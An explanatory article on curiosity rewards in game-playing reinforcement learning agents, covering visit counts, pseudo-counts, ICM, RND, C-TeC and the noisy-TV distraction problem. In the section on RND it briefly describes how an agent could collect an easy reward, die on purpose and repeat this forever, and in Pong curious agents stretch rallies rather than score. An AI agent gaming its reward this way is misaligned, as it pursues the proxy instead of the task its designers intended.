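# Curiosity-driven exploration in game-playing AI agents: how it works, what the agents learn about their world, and whether it is safe

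## What is a curiosity reward, and why would a game-playing agent need one?

Curiosity-driven exploration is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, gets better at a task by trial and error. An agent normally learns from points that the task supplies. A curiosity-driven agent also gives itself a reward when it meets something new or something it failed to predict. The first such systems date from around 1990. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried the technique on many video games, including old Atari games in which points are so rare that a player pressing buttons at random hardly ever scores. It has helped agents get far into some of these games, but it also fails in some odd ways.

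### Learning Breakout by trial and error

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks at the top. *IxDRL* (2023), which presents a toolkit for explaining the behaviour of trained agents, describes how the game works for an agent. The agent has five lives and loses one whenever the ball gets past the paddle. It receives a positive reward for each brick it breaks, and it can take four actions: do nothing, fire, move right and move left.

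At each step, the agent receives an observation, here the last four screen images, because a single image would not show which way the ball is moving. It then picks an action, using a rule called its policy. The game returns a new screen and, if a brick broke, a game reward (researchers usually write "extrinsic reward"). *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) explains that this reward comes from a critic rather than a teacher, because it grades what the agent did without telling it what the right action would have been.

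Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a well-known agent of this kind at the AI company DeepMind. They gave a neural network the screen images, the changes in score, a signal for the end of the game and the list of possible actions, and nothing else. For each action the network estimates how much reward will follow. Later rewards count for less: a point t steps away is worth γ^t points now, where γ is a number a little below 1. (With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37.)

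After each move, the agent adds the reward it just got to its discounted best estimate for the next screen, then corrects its estimate for that move toward this sum. Over many games, these corrections pass credit for a broken brick back from the moment of impact to the paddle movement that sent the ball there. After 10 million frames of training, the agent averaged 168 points at Breakout. An expert human player with about two hours of practice scored 31, and random button-pressing scored 1.2.

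In Breakout, random play scores about 1.2 points a game, so the agent starts getting rewards it can learn from almost immediately. The student project *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this as a dense reward, since the agent earns points for every brick it breaks.

### Exploration and exploitation

An agent that has learned a decent way to play can either repeat what has worked so far (exploitation) or try something else in the hope of finding better (exploration). Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, point out that the agent usually doesn't know the highest possible reward, so it can't tell whether a better strategy exists. If it stops exploring too early, it gets stuck with a mediocre strategy, but it has to stop at some point to perfect a good one.

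Some algorithms provably strike the best balance between exploration and exploitation in simple problems, where an action earns a reward but doesn't change the situation. According to Chen and colleagues, no such algorithm is known for the general settings in which people use reinforcement learning, so practitioners use rules of thumb. The most common is ε-greedy, in which the agent makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise makes the move it estimates is best. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there.

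### When random moves find nothing

This is fine for Breakout. It breaks down when the reward is sparse, meaning that random play almost never reaches it.

Suppose a game gives its first point only after 20 correct moves in a row, and only one of three possible moves is correct each time. A random player gets the first move right with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 1/9, and all 20 with probability (1/3)^20, or about 1 in 3.5 billion. An Atari game runs at 60 frames a second, and the DeepMind agent chose an action on every fourth frame in most games, or 15 times a second. At that speed, 3.5 billion tries of 20 moves each would take nearly 150 years. Each extra move in the sequence triples the wait, and ten extra moves multiply it by 59,049, so faster computers are only a limited help.

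Salimans and Chen (2018) state in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that if reaching the first reward takes a precise sequence of N actions, the time a random agent needs to find it grows exponentially with N. They confirmed this on a toy problem in which an agent follows a path along a cliff. At each point, one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. The training time of a standard learning algorithm rose exponentially with the length of the path.

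The usual real example is Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, in which the player collects keys and jewels in rooms full of traps and enemies. The first level has 24 rooms. The first points come from a key in the opening room, and Salimans and Chen divide the route to it into five stages: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a rolling skull, and up a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each stage. If the agent had a one in ten chance of completing each stage, it would have a one in 100,000 chance of reaching the key.

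The real game is easier than the 20-move example, because slightly different timings also work. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. DeepMind's agent with ε-greedy exploration trained for far longer than that, yet it still scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

The method probably explains this result. Once ε has fallen to 0.1, the agent moves at random only a tenth of the time, so it probably covers less ground than a purely random player would. It also learns from samples drawn evenly from a large memory of recent play (a million frames in the 2013 version), where one lucky grab of the key is a single entry. Rewards remain rare even after the agent gets the key. A perfect player can still go hundreds of steps between rewards in this game, according to *Randomized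 Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

People can help the agent by choosing where it starts. Salimans and Chen recorded one human playthrough and started the agent from a point just before the key, then from earlier and earlier points until it started at the beginning. On their cliff path, this made training time grow quadratically instead of exponentially. People can also write extra rewards by hand. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a Breakout agent received extra reward for keeping its paddle under the ball. This sped up early learning a lot but stopped helping once the agent had mastered that skill. Both methods need someone who already knows the game.

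### Paying the agent to explore

A curiosity reward is a kind of intrinsic reward, which *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) defines as one "the agent generates for itself", independently of the task at hand. The reward is high when the agent reaches a screen it has rarely seen, or when it wrongly predicts what will happen next. It shrinks as the agent gets used to the place.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent would get a small curiosity reward the first few times it climbed down the first ladder, long before it reached any key. As the ladder grew familiar, that reward would fade, and reaching the rope would bring a larger one. In the example with 20 moves, suppose that each right move led somewhere new and was rewarded at once, that wrong moves led nowhere new, and that the agent kept what it had learned. It would then need about three tries per move, or 60 in all, instead of 3.5 billion. Real games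 are less tidy because many wrong turns also lead somewhere new, but the basic reason for using a curiosity reward is that it breaks one impractically long search into many short ones.

The usual way to combine the two rewards is to add them up:

total reward = game reward + β × curiosity reward

Here β is a number, zero or larger, that the designer chooses (Chen and colleagues write λ). The agent then learns to maximise the total reward over time, with the same learning algorithm as before. Barto, following the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, stresses that curiosity needs no separate machinery, only another source of reward.

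Suppose an agent can either fetch a gem worth 1 point or walk down a corridor it has never seen, which has a curiosity reward of 4. With β = 0, the corridor is worth nothing and the agent fetches the gem, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. With β = 0.1, the corridor is worth 0.4, so the agent still chooses the gem. With β = 0.5, the corridor is worth 2, so the agent explores it until repeated visits bring the curiosity reward below 2 and the gem is worth more again. Without the gem, every choice earns zero points from the game, so any β above zero sends the agent down the corridor. A curiosity reward is therefore most useful where the game offers no points, and the exact size of β starts to matter once points are available.

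With a large β, the agent may never pursue the points. Chen and colleagues built a small map to show this, with a task reward at the top and a corridor along the bottom. Coloured dots appeared in new positions in the corridor in every episode, so they never became familiar. The agent with a curiosity reward drifted along the corridor and did worse than one trained on the task reward alone.

The same thing seems to happen in real games. Across 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that an agent with a popular curiosity reward would beat an agent without one at 0.49, or about even, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.52. The effect varied widely between games. Curiosity helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt in James Bond. They also tried several weights for the curiosity reward on a handful of games. No single weight was best in all of them, and the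 best weight for a given game was hard to predict. For example, James Bond is considered easy to explore, yet a high weight did better there than a low one.

A value of β means little unless you know the units of the curiosity reward. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) used 0.05 for Montezuma's Revenge, a value chosen by a coarse search. The best weight can also change during training, with more exploration early on and less later. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a method that adjusts the balance as the agent learns. The estimated probability that their agent beat the one without curiosity was 0.65.

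Researchers can also drop the game reward and leave the agent with curiosity alone. Pulkit Agrawal, Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley did this with Super Mario Bros., as Quanta Magazine reported. Pressing "down" never did anything, so the agent soon predicted the result perfectly and no longer got a reward for pressing it. Pressing "up" had many different effects, so it kept producing rewards. Within seconds Mario was hopping to the right, where new scenery appeared. The agent received no penalty for dying but learned to avoid it anyway, because dying kept it from seeing anything new.

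The agent got about halfway through the first level, to a gap that took 15 or 16 exact actions in a row to cross, much like the example with 20 moves. It fell in every time, learned to predict the fall, and then had no reason to go back. (Agrawal partly blamed the controls, which the agent could press only at fixed intervals.) Curiosity alone got the agent to play, but its reward wasn't tied to finishing the level.

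### Where the idea came from

The idea started in psychology. In 1960, Daniel Berlyne explained exploration as the pursuit of a good balance between the novel and the familiar. Psychologists later called motivation intrinsic when someone does something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic when they do it for a prize or a salary. Barto warns that this distinction is hard to define formally. An animal's own nervous system produces even the reward signal for eating, so "intrinsic" can't simply mean "from the inside".

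Barto traces the idea in computing back to Douglas Lenat's AM, a 1976 program that used rules about what was interesting to direct its search. Schmidhuber's version is the closest to today's agents. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a controller that acts and a "world model" that learns to predict the results of those actions. Schmidhuber defined curiosity there as the desire to improve that model. His earlier design, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, rewarded the controller whenever the model's prediction was wrong. As the model improved, the rewards fell, and the controller got "bored" and moved on.

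The 1991 paper replaced it with a reward for improvement in the predictions, because some things stay unpredictable no matter how long an agent watches them. It added this reward to any reward from outside, which is the sum given above with β set to 1. In a test world with 100 states, partly random and partly regular, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than when the controller explored at random. The world was very small, and the test measured how well the system predicted its surroundings, not how many points it won.

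In the 2000s, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan built on Berlyne and applied the approach to robots, using progress in learning as the internal reward. Oudeyer later told Quanta Magazine that a body helps because it limits what an agent can do, whereas a curious agent without such limits finds surprises everywhere and its behaviour ends up looking like random exploration. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes current curiosity-driven agents as typically seeking either novelty or information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the way its environment works.

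### Curiosity as a goal and as a means

An agent can look for information without a curiosity reward. With β = 0, a well-trained agent may still open a door to check for a key, because keys lead to points. This is instrumental information-seeking, and it stops when the information no longer helps the agent score. A curious agent is rewarded for opening the door even if nothing behind it could earn points.

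## How is curiosity turned into a number the agent can maximise?

The learning algorithm needs the curiosity reward as a single number after each move, so the designer needs a formula that measures how unfamiliar a screen is. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic rewards and classed seven of them as curiosity. All seven use a predictive model, but they differ in what the model predicts and how the result becomes a reward. The simplest formula instead counts how often the agent has seen a screen.

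### Counting visits

Suppose an agent walks around a map of 100 squares and keeps a tally, N, of its visits to each square. This only requires storing 100 numbers. A lower tally means the square is newer to the agent. The agent's curiosity reward for reaching a square is 1/√N, so it gets 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

The reward uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average of N measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The reward therefore roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a square. Bellemare and colleagues point to a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman that adds β/√N to the estimated value of each action and has a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible play. They also cite a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng, which rules out this kind of guarantee for any reward that falls as fast as 1/N.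 After 100 visits, 1/N has dropped to 0.01, and the agent may stop exploring a place before it has seen enough of it.

Tallies don't work on game screens because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues shrank each Atari frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still leaves 8^1764 possible images, a number with nearly 1,600 digits. Only a small fraction of these images can occur in any one game, but in Montezuma's Revenge, moving the rolling skull one pixel to the left is enough to make a new screen. When the agent reaches a screen, its tally is therefore almost always zero, so almost every screen earns the same reward and the agent has no reason to prefer one direction over another.

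### Getting a count from a probability

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible screen based on the screens it has received so far. For each screen it meets, the agent takes three steps:

1. It reads off the screen's probability, ρ, before the model has learned from that screen.
2. It trains the model on the screen once.
3. It reads off the new probability, ρ′, which should be a little higher.

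With an ordinary tally, both numbers would be easy to work out. A screen seen N times in n steps has probability ρ = N/n, and one more sighting makes this ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues ran the calculation backwards. They took ρ and ρ′ from the model and solved the two equations for N and n. The first equation gives n = N/ρ, and putting that into the second gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

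This N is called a pseudo-count. If the model is a plain tally and the agent has seen a screen 3 times in 100 steps, then ρ = 3/100 = 0.03 and ρ′ = 4/101, or about 0.0396. The top of the fraction is 0.03 × 0.9604 ≈ 0.0288 and the bottom is 0.0396 − 0.03 = 0.0096, so N = 3, which matches the true count.

The pseudo-count then goes into the reward, already multiplied by its weight β = 0.05:

β × curiosity reward = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

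The 0.01 prevents division by zero. With N = 3, the agent gets 0.05/√3.01, or about 0.029. It gets 0.5, about 17 times as much, for a screen with a pseudo-count of 0, and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100.

The formula is more useful for screens that the agent has never seen. The probability of any exact screen is tiny, and for tiny probabilities the pseudo-count is very nearly 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1), so only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Suppose the agent returns to the opening room of Montezuma's Revenge and the skull is in a slightly new position. The model has learned from many similar screens, so training on this one might raise its probability by only 1%, which gives a pseudo-count of 100 and a reward of 0.005. In a room with a new layout, training might make the screen 100 times more probable, which gives a pseudo-count of about 0.01 and a reward of about 0.35.

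This agent's measure of novelty therefore depends on which frames the density model treats as similar. Bellemare and colleagues used a simple model that predicts each pixel from a few neighbours above it and to its left, then multiplies the predictions together. They tested it on Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Their agent waited for 250,000 frames, pressed "up" for the next 250,000, and then repeated the cycle. When the chicken first reached the far side, the pseudo-count was almost zero. It then grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time.

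The pseudo-counts were inaccurate, though. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, but the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers and had the wrong ratio. They did put the two places in the right order, which is probably what matters most for exploration.

Training on a screen must not lower the probability the model gives it, or the pseudo-count comes out negative. The model also has to learn more slowly as it gathers experience, according to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the simple model with PixelCNN, a neural network for modelling images. If a model instead always shifted 1% of its probability to the latest screen, the formula would give N = 99ρ. A screen that made up 3% of the agent's experience would then have a pseudo-count of about 3 whether the agent had taken a thousand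 steps or a million, so the reward for seeing it would never fade. Another way around the problem of unique screens is to group them by their features and keep an approximate count for each group in a hash table.

Bellemare and colleagues compared several reward formulas across 60 Atari games. After 200 million frames, 1/√N did better overall than a reward based on how much the model's prediction had improved. The 1/N version did poorly, which fits the theory, and the researchers suspect that it falls too abruptly after the first few visits. They ran 16 copies of the game in parallel, each with its own density model, and synchronised the models every 250,000 steps. The setup used less than 32 GB of memory for most games and hardly changed the training time.

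### Predicting what an action will do

The density model in these experiments measures how unusual a screen is. It does not use the order of events or the agent's actions, so it cannot detect whether the agent helped produce that screen. A prediction-error reward, like the one in Schmidhuber's 1990 design, depends on the error in the agent's prediction of what its own move will do.

If the reward is the agent's error in predicting the next screen pixel by pixel, the agent can get stuck watching something random, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where every leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching the tree. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions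 instead, but Pathak and colleagues argue that nobody had a practical way to compute this at scale.

They divide the things that can change what an agent sees into those it controls, those it doesn't control but that can affect it (a vehicle with another driver, for example), and those that do neither, like the leaves. A good curiosity reward should respond to the first two and ignore the leaves. They didn't want to write a list of important objects for every game, so they built a system that learns what to ignore. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, has three parts, all of them neural networks that train while the agent plays:

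1. The encoder, φ, turns an observation s into a short list of numbers, φ(s), called features.
2. The inverse model receives the features of two consecutive observations, φ(s_t) and φ(s_t+1), and guesses which action a_t the agent took between them.
3. The forward model receives φ(s_t) and the action a_t, and predicts the features of the next observation. Its prediction is φ̂(s_t+1).

The reward is the forward model's error:

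curiosity reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s_t+1) − φ(s_t+1)‖²

The bars and the square mean that you subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add up the squares. The designer chooses the scaling factor η. Suppose there are only two features, and the forward model predicts (0.8, 0.1) while the encoder returns (0.2, 0.9). The differences are 0.6 and −0.8, their squares add up to 1, and the reward is 0.5η. After some practice, the forward model predicts (0.3, 0.8) for the same move. The squares now add up to 0.02, and the reward drops to 0.01η.

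The inverse model makes the features useful. During training, the program compares the guessed action with the real one and adjusts both the inverse model and the encoder to improve the next guess. If Mario moved up the screen, the agent probably pressed "jump", so Mario's position helps with the guess and the encoder learns to include it. The position of a cloud doesn't help, because the cloud would have drifted the same way whatever the agent pressed, so the encoder isn't trained to include it. If the features leave out the cloud, the forward model never has to predict it, and the cloud can't produce a reward.

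The inverse model also discourages the encoder from returning the same list of features for every screen. If the encoder were trained only to make the forward model accurate, it could do this, and the forward model's predictions would always be correct. The agent would then get no curiosity reward. But the inverse model can't identify the agent's action from identical features, so training to reduce its errors pushes the encoder to produce features that differ between screens.

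The argument is more convincing for things the agent controls than for things that only affect it. The rolling skull in Montezuma's Revenge follows its own path whatever the agent presses. Until the skull touches the agent, its position may not help much in guessing the last action, so the encoder could leave it out just as it leaves out a cloud. The inverse model also compares only consecutive observations, so its training doesn't directly connect a switch to a door it opens ten seconds later. Pathak and colleagues say that good features should cover everything that can affect the agent, but the training task doesn't guarantee this.

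ICM takes more computation than counting visits to states because it trains three extra networks alongside the policy, but none of them generates an image of the next screen. The observations were also small, each consisting of four grey frames of 42 by 42 pixels.

*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) still uses the ICM formula but adjusts the reward it produces. The method subtracts the average reward of the current batch of moves, divides by the batch's standard deviation and sets anything negative to zero, so only moves with above-average surprise earn a curiosity reward. It then replaces the fixed weight β with a small network that outputs a different weight for each situation. Training raises the weight where surprises tend to come before game rewards and lowers it elsewhere.

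This makes sense once the agent starts receiving game rewards. But if a batch contains no game reward, the surprises have nothing to correlate with, and the network is trained only to return its weights to a default value. The method therefore seems least useful before the agent scores its first point, which is the hardest stage of a game like Montezuma's Revenge. Nguyen and Nguyen tested it on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, where it learned faster than ICM with a fixed weight.

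### Copying a random network

An agent doesn't have to predict anything about the game to find out whether a screen is familiar. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave theirs an arbitrary prediction problem. Their method, usually called RND, uses two neural networks. The target network, f, starts with random settings and never changes. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers that means nothing. The predictor network, f̂, trains on the screens the agent visits, and its task is to output the same list as the target. The reward is its error:

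curiosity reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the target turns the opening room into (2, −1), and the untrained predictor outputs (0, 0). The error is 4 + 1 = 5. After many visits, the predictor outputs (1.9, −0.9), and the error falls to 0.02. Then the agent reaches a second room, which the target turns into (−1, 3). The predictor has never trained on this room and outputs (1.5, −0.5), so the error rises to 18.5.

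This works because a neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training examples. The predictor can't work out the target's outputs for the second room from what it learned in the first, so it has to train on the second room, or on something similar, to get them right. A large error is therefore a sign that the agent hasn't seen many screens like this one.

Burda and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The zeros stood for screens the agent sees all the time, and the other digit stood for rare ones. They varied the share of the rare digit but kept the total number of examples the same, then measured the predictor's error on new images of the rare digit. The error was smaller when the predictor had trained on more examples of that digit.

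"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons a prediction can be wrong: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks information or is too simple for the task, or training failed to find a good solution. Only the first is a sign of novelty. RND avoids the second because its target always gives the same answer for the same screen, and the third because its predictor can be the same kind of network as the target. Each new frame of television static is still a new screen, though, so it can still produce a prediction error.

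Burda and colleagues plotted an agent's curiosity reward throughout a game of Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. Many of the spikes came when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, got past a difficult obstacle or picked up an object. The torch produced a large spike, while events the agent had met a few times before produced smaller ones. So RND responded to many of the events a human player would notice, even though its reward is only an error in copying meaningless numbers.

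RND also takes little computation, because the reward needs just one pass through the networks for each batch of screens and no model of what actions do. Burda and colleagues argue that methods based on pseudo-counts or information gain are difficult to run on large numbers of parallel games. They ran most of their experiments on 128 games at once, for a total of nearly 2 billion frames.

This method needs careful scaling. The target can't adapt to its inputs, so if they vary too little, its output is almost the same for every screen. Burda and colleagues therefore subtracted each pixel's running average and divided the result by its running standard deviation. They got the first estimates from a short period of random play. They also divided the curiosity reward by a running estimate of its spread, because prediction errors differ in size between games and shrink during training.

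An agent's expected future reward normally stops at "game over". For a curious agent, this makes dying look worse than it is, because the agent can start again and carry on exploring. Burda and colleagues therefore let the curiosity reward continue into the next game. They still stopped the game reward at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. Since the two rewards follow different rules, the network estimates their future totals separately and adds the estimates together. Agents trained on curiosity alone found more rooms when their reward continued after "game over".

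RND's reward would disappear if the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible screen, including ones the agent hasn't reached. Burda and colleagues argue that ordinary training doesn't generalise this far, and they cite the MNIST test as evidence. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of RND, which are that someone has to choose the random network's starting values properly and that the reward disappears over time. These claims can both be true, because the MNIST test shows that rare digits still stand out after a limited amount of training. An agent may train on billions of frames, which gives the predictor much longer to learn what all the rooms have in common.

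Later variants keep the two networks but change the details. In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), for example, the target's output for each screen is a random draw from a normal distribution instead of a fixed list. This is meant to make the rewards more consistent and allow an exact analysis of how they shrink. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different screens are independent, but according to the paper, this may not hold for similar screens.

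### Rewarding moves with unpredictable futures

ICM bases its reward on the next step, and RND on the current screen alone. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on what happens later. Its method, C-TeC, uses contrastive learning, in which a program learns to give similar descriptions to things that belong together and different descriptions to things that don't. Here, two moments belong together if one follows the other in the same stretch of play.

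C-TeC has two encoders. One turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s_t, a_t). The other turns a later state into a list, ψ(s_f). For each training example, the program takes a moment from stored play and picks a later state from the same run, with nearer states more likely than distant ones. It moves the two lists closer together and pushes the first list away from states that came from other examples. The distance between two lists ends up small if the later state often follows from the earlier move and large if it rarely does. The reward is that distance, measured for a state that really did follow:

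curiosity reward = ‖φ(s_t, a_t) − ψ(s_f)‖

The reward for a move is high if its actual consequences were hard to foresee. Mohamed and colleagues also calculate that the average reward would be the sum of two terms if the encoders had learned perfectly. The first, which they call "surprise", is larger when a move can lead to many different futures. The second, "familiarity", is larger when those futures are states the agent has already visited often.

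Suppose a junction leads equally often to four rooms, each of which makes up 10% of what the agent has seen. The surprise term is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the familiarity term is ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30, so the total is about −0.92. In this idealised version the total is never above zero, and only the ranking matters. A corridor that always leads to a different room, also 10% of what the agent has seen, gets 0 − 2.30 = −2.30, so the agent prefers the junction. If the junction's four rooms each made up only 1% instead, its total would be 1.39 − 4.61 = −3.22, and the agent would prefer the corridor.

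This is the opposite of counting, where the rarest rooms are worth the most. Mohamed and colleagues accept this, and say high rewards should go to states that the agent has already visited but that are far away in time, not to states it has never visited. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they credit the reward with sending agents to unfamiliar states. This discrepancy may arise because the encoders are never perfect in practice. Where the encoders haven't learned what leads to what, the distances are too large and the agent gets extra reward, much as it would from a prediction error. In one test, they replaced the two encoders with a single network that took all the inputs together. Exploration got much worse, so the idealised formula can't be the whole explanation.

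Unlike the ICM and RND rewards, the C-TeC reward doesn't shrink towards zero as the agent gets to know its world. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this may be why their agents covered more ground than ICM and RND agents in simulated robot tasks. One C-TeC agent, a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, learned to escape by jumping over the wall, which no agent trained with the other methods did. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, C-TeC agents with no game reward unlocked more achievements than ICM or RND agents. Training took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

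In Craftax, these agents received 1,345 numbers that listed their health, their inventory and the blocks and creatures nearby. None of the agents saw a screen, and Mohamed and colleagues leave pixels to future work, so the results don't show whether C-TeC would beat RND on Atari, where much of the difficulty is finding out which pixels matter.

It is also unclear how much looking far ahead contributed to the Craftax result. The method discounts later states by a factor γ, just as agents discount later rewards. In the robot tasks, a value of 0.99 generally worked well, which means looking about 99 steps ahead on average. In Craftax, Mohamed and colleagues used 0.3, which puts about 97% of the weight on the current state and the next two, so the reward depended almost entirely on what happened immediately after each move, as it does in ICM.

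## Why do curious agents get distracted, and what fixes it?

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, found that curiosity alone can get an agent through several levels of Super Mario Bros., but can also keep an agent in front of a television showing random pictures. They tested curious agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a Pong game in which curious agents played both sides, two simulated-robot tasks and two versions of a 3D maze.

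### Playing without a score

Outside the mazes, the agents' only reward was the error in predicting the features of the next screen, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The researchers used the game score only to measure how well the agents played. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the aim of the game. In Breakout, for example, an agent that got one point for every moment it stayed alive would have to keep hitting the ball, so it would score well without any curiosity.

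Burda and colleagues wanted features that were compact, kept all the important information and stayed stable during training. They compared four options, and each involved a compromise:

- Raw pixels lose nothing and never change, but four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels come to 28,224 numbers.
- Random features come from a network with fixed random settings. They are stable but may miss something important.
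- Inverse-model features are the kind the Intrinsic Curiosity Module uses. They are compact, but they change during training and may miss things the agent can't directly affect.
- Autoencoder features come from a network that learns to compress each screen and rebuild it. They keep most of the information, possibly including noise, and they also change during training.

Raw pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. The autoencoder did well but was somewhat unstable, so the researchers ran only inverse-model features and random features on all 48 Atari games. Agents with inverse-model features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. (A figure caption in the same paper gives about 71% and 67% for most of training.) Inverse-model features beat random features in 55% of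 the games.

Some agents did much better than random play. In Breakout, breaking bricks creates new patterns that are harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so an agent that seeks prediction errors has a reason to keep the ball in play, and scores points as a by-product. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

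Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so finding something new often means making progress. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. In Pong, the games got longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising the number of bounces. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the Atari emulator.

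### A television in the maze

The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. It received 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-model features, although some agents reached the goal consistently after enough training. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz that agents sometimes left the television, but only when their surroundings seemed more interesting than the next channel. This means that something nearby produced a larger prediction error, and so a larger reward, than the television did.

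In the noisy-TV problem, the agent has a remote control that changes the picture on a TV. Inverse-model features can exclude movement the agent doesn't cause, such as leaves blowing in the wind, but the TV picture depends on the agent's action. A new picture helps the network identify that the agent pressed the button, so the network may learn to include the picture in its features. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) makes the same distinction between noise in the surroundings, which these features can handle, and noise the agent causes, which makes them fail.

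Burda and colleagues built the television because they hadn't seen the problem in their game experiments, but it can happen in an ordinary game. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a developer who ran into a version of it while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the images of bushes are naturally noisy.

Anything too hard for the model to predict can distract the agent, even if it isn't random. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but predicting where each one will end up is so hard that the robot could keep playing with them and ignore everything else.

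### Surprise and information

Curious agents get distracted because prediction error doesn't separate what they haven't learned yet from what they can't learn. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

The surprise of an outcome, in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent gave it. If the agent knows a coin is fair, heads and tails each have probability 1/2, so every flip carries 1 bit of surprise. But the flips never change the agent's beliefs about the coin, so it gains no information about it.

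The agent also knows that another coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first flip again carries 1 bit of surprise, but it also reveals which kind of coin it is, so the agent gains 1 bit of information. After that, the agent can predict every flip, so surprise and information gain are both zero.

After 100 flips of each coin, an agent rewarded for surprise has received 100 bits from the fair coin and 1 bit from the other, so it learns to keep flipping the fair coin. An agent rewarded for information has received nothing from the fair coin and 1 bit from the other. In general:

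expected surprise = expected information gain + randomness that would remain if the agent knew how the world worked

The fair coin's 1 bit of surprise is all randomness, while the 1 bit from the other coin's first flip is all information. A television with 100 equally likely pictures would produce log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of surprise at every press of the button, even after the agent had learned everything about it. A good curiosity reward would count only the information, and there are three main ways to attempt this.

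### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 solution was to reward improvement in the agent's predictions:

curiosity reward = error before the update − error after the update

On random pictures, the model is on average just as wrong after an update as before it, so the reward averages out at zero. The difficulty is working out how wrong the old model would have been about an observation that the agent has only just made. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network, g, to estimate this. Their reward is

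curiosity reward = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t

where o_t is the observation, a_t is the action and ε_t is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error. Suppose that in a new corridor the error was 0.20 before the last update and is 0.10 now. With natural logarithms, the reward is ln 0.20 − ln 0.10, or about 0.69. If the error for the television was 0.25 both times, its reward is zero.

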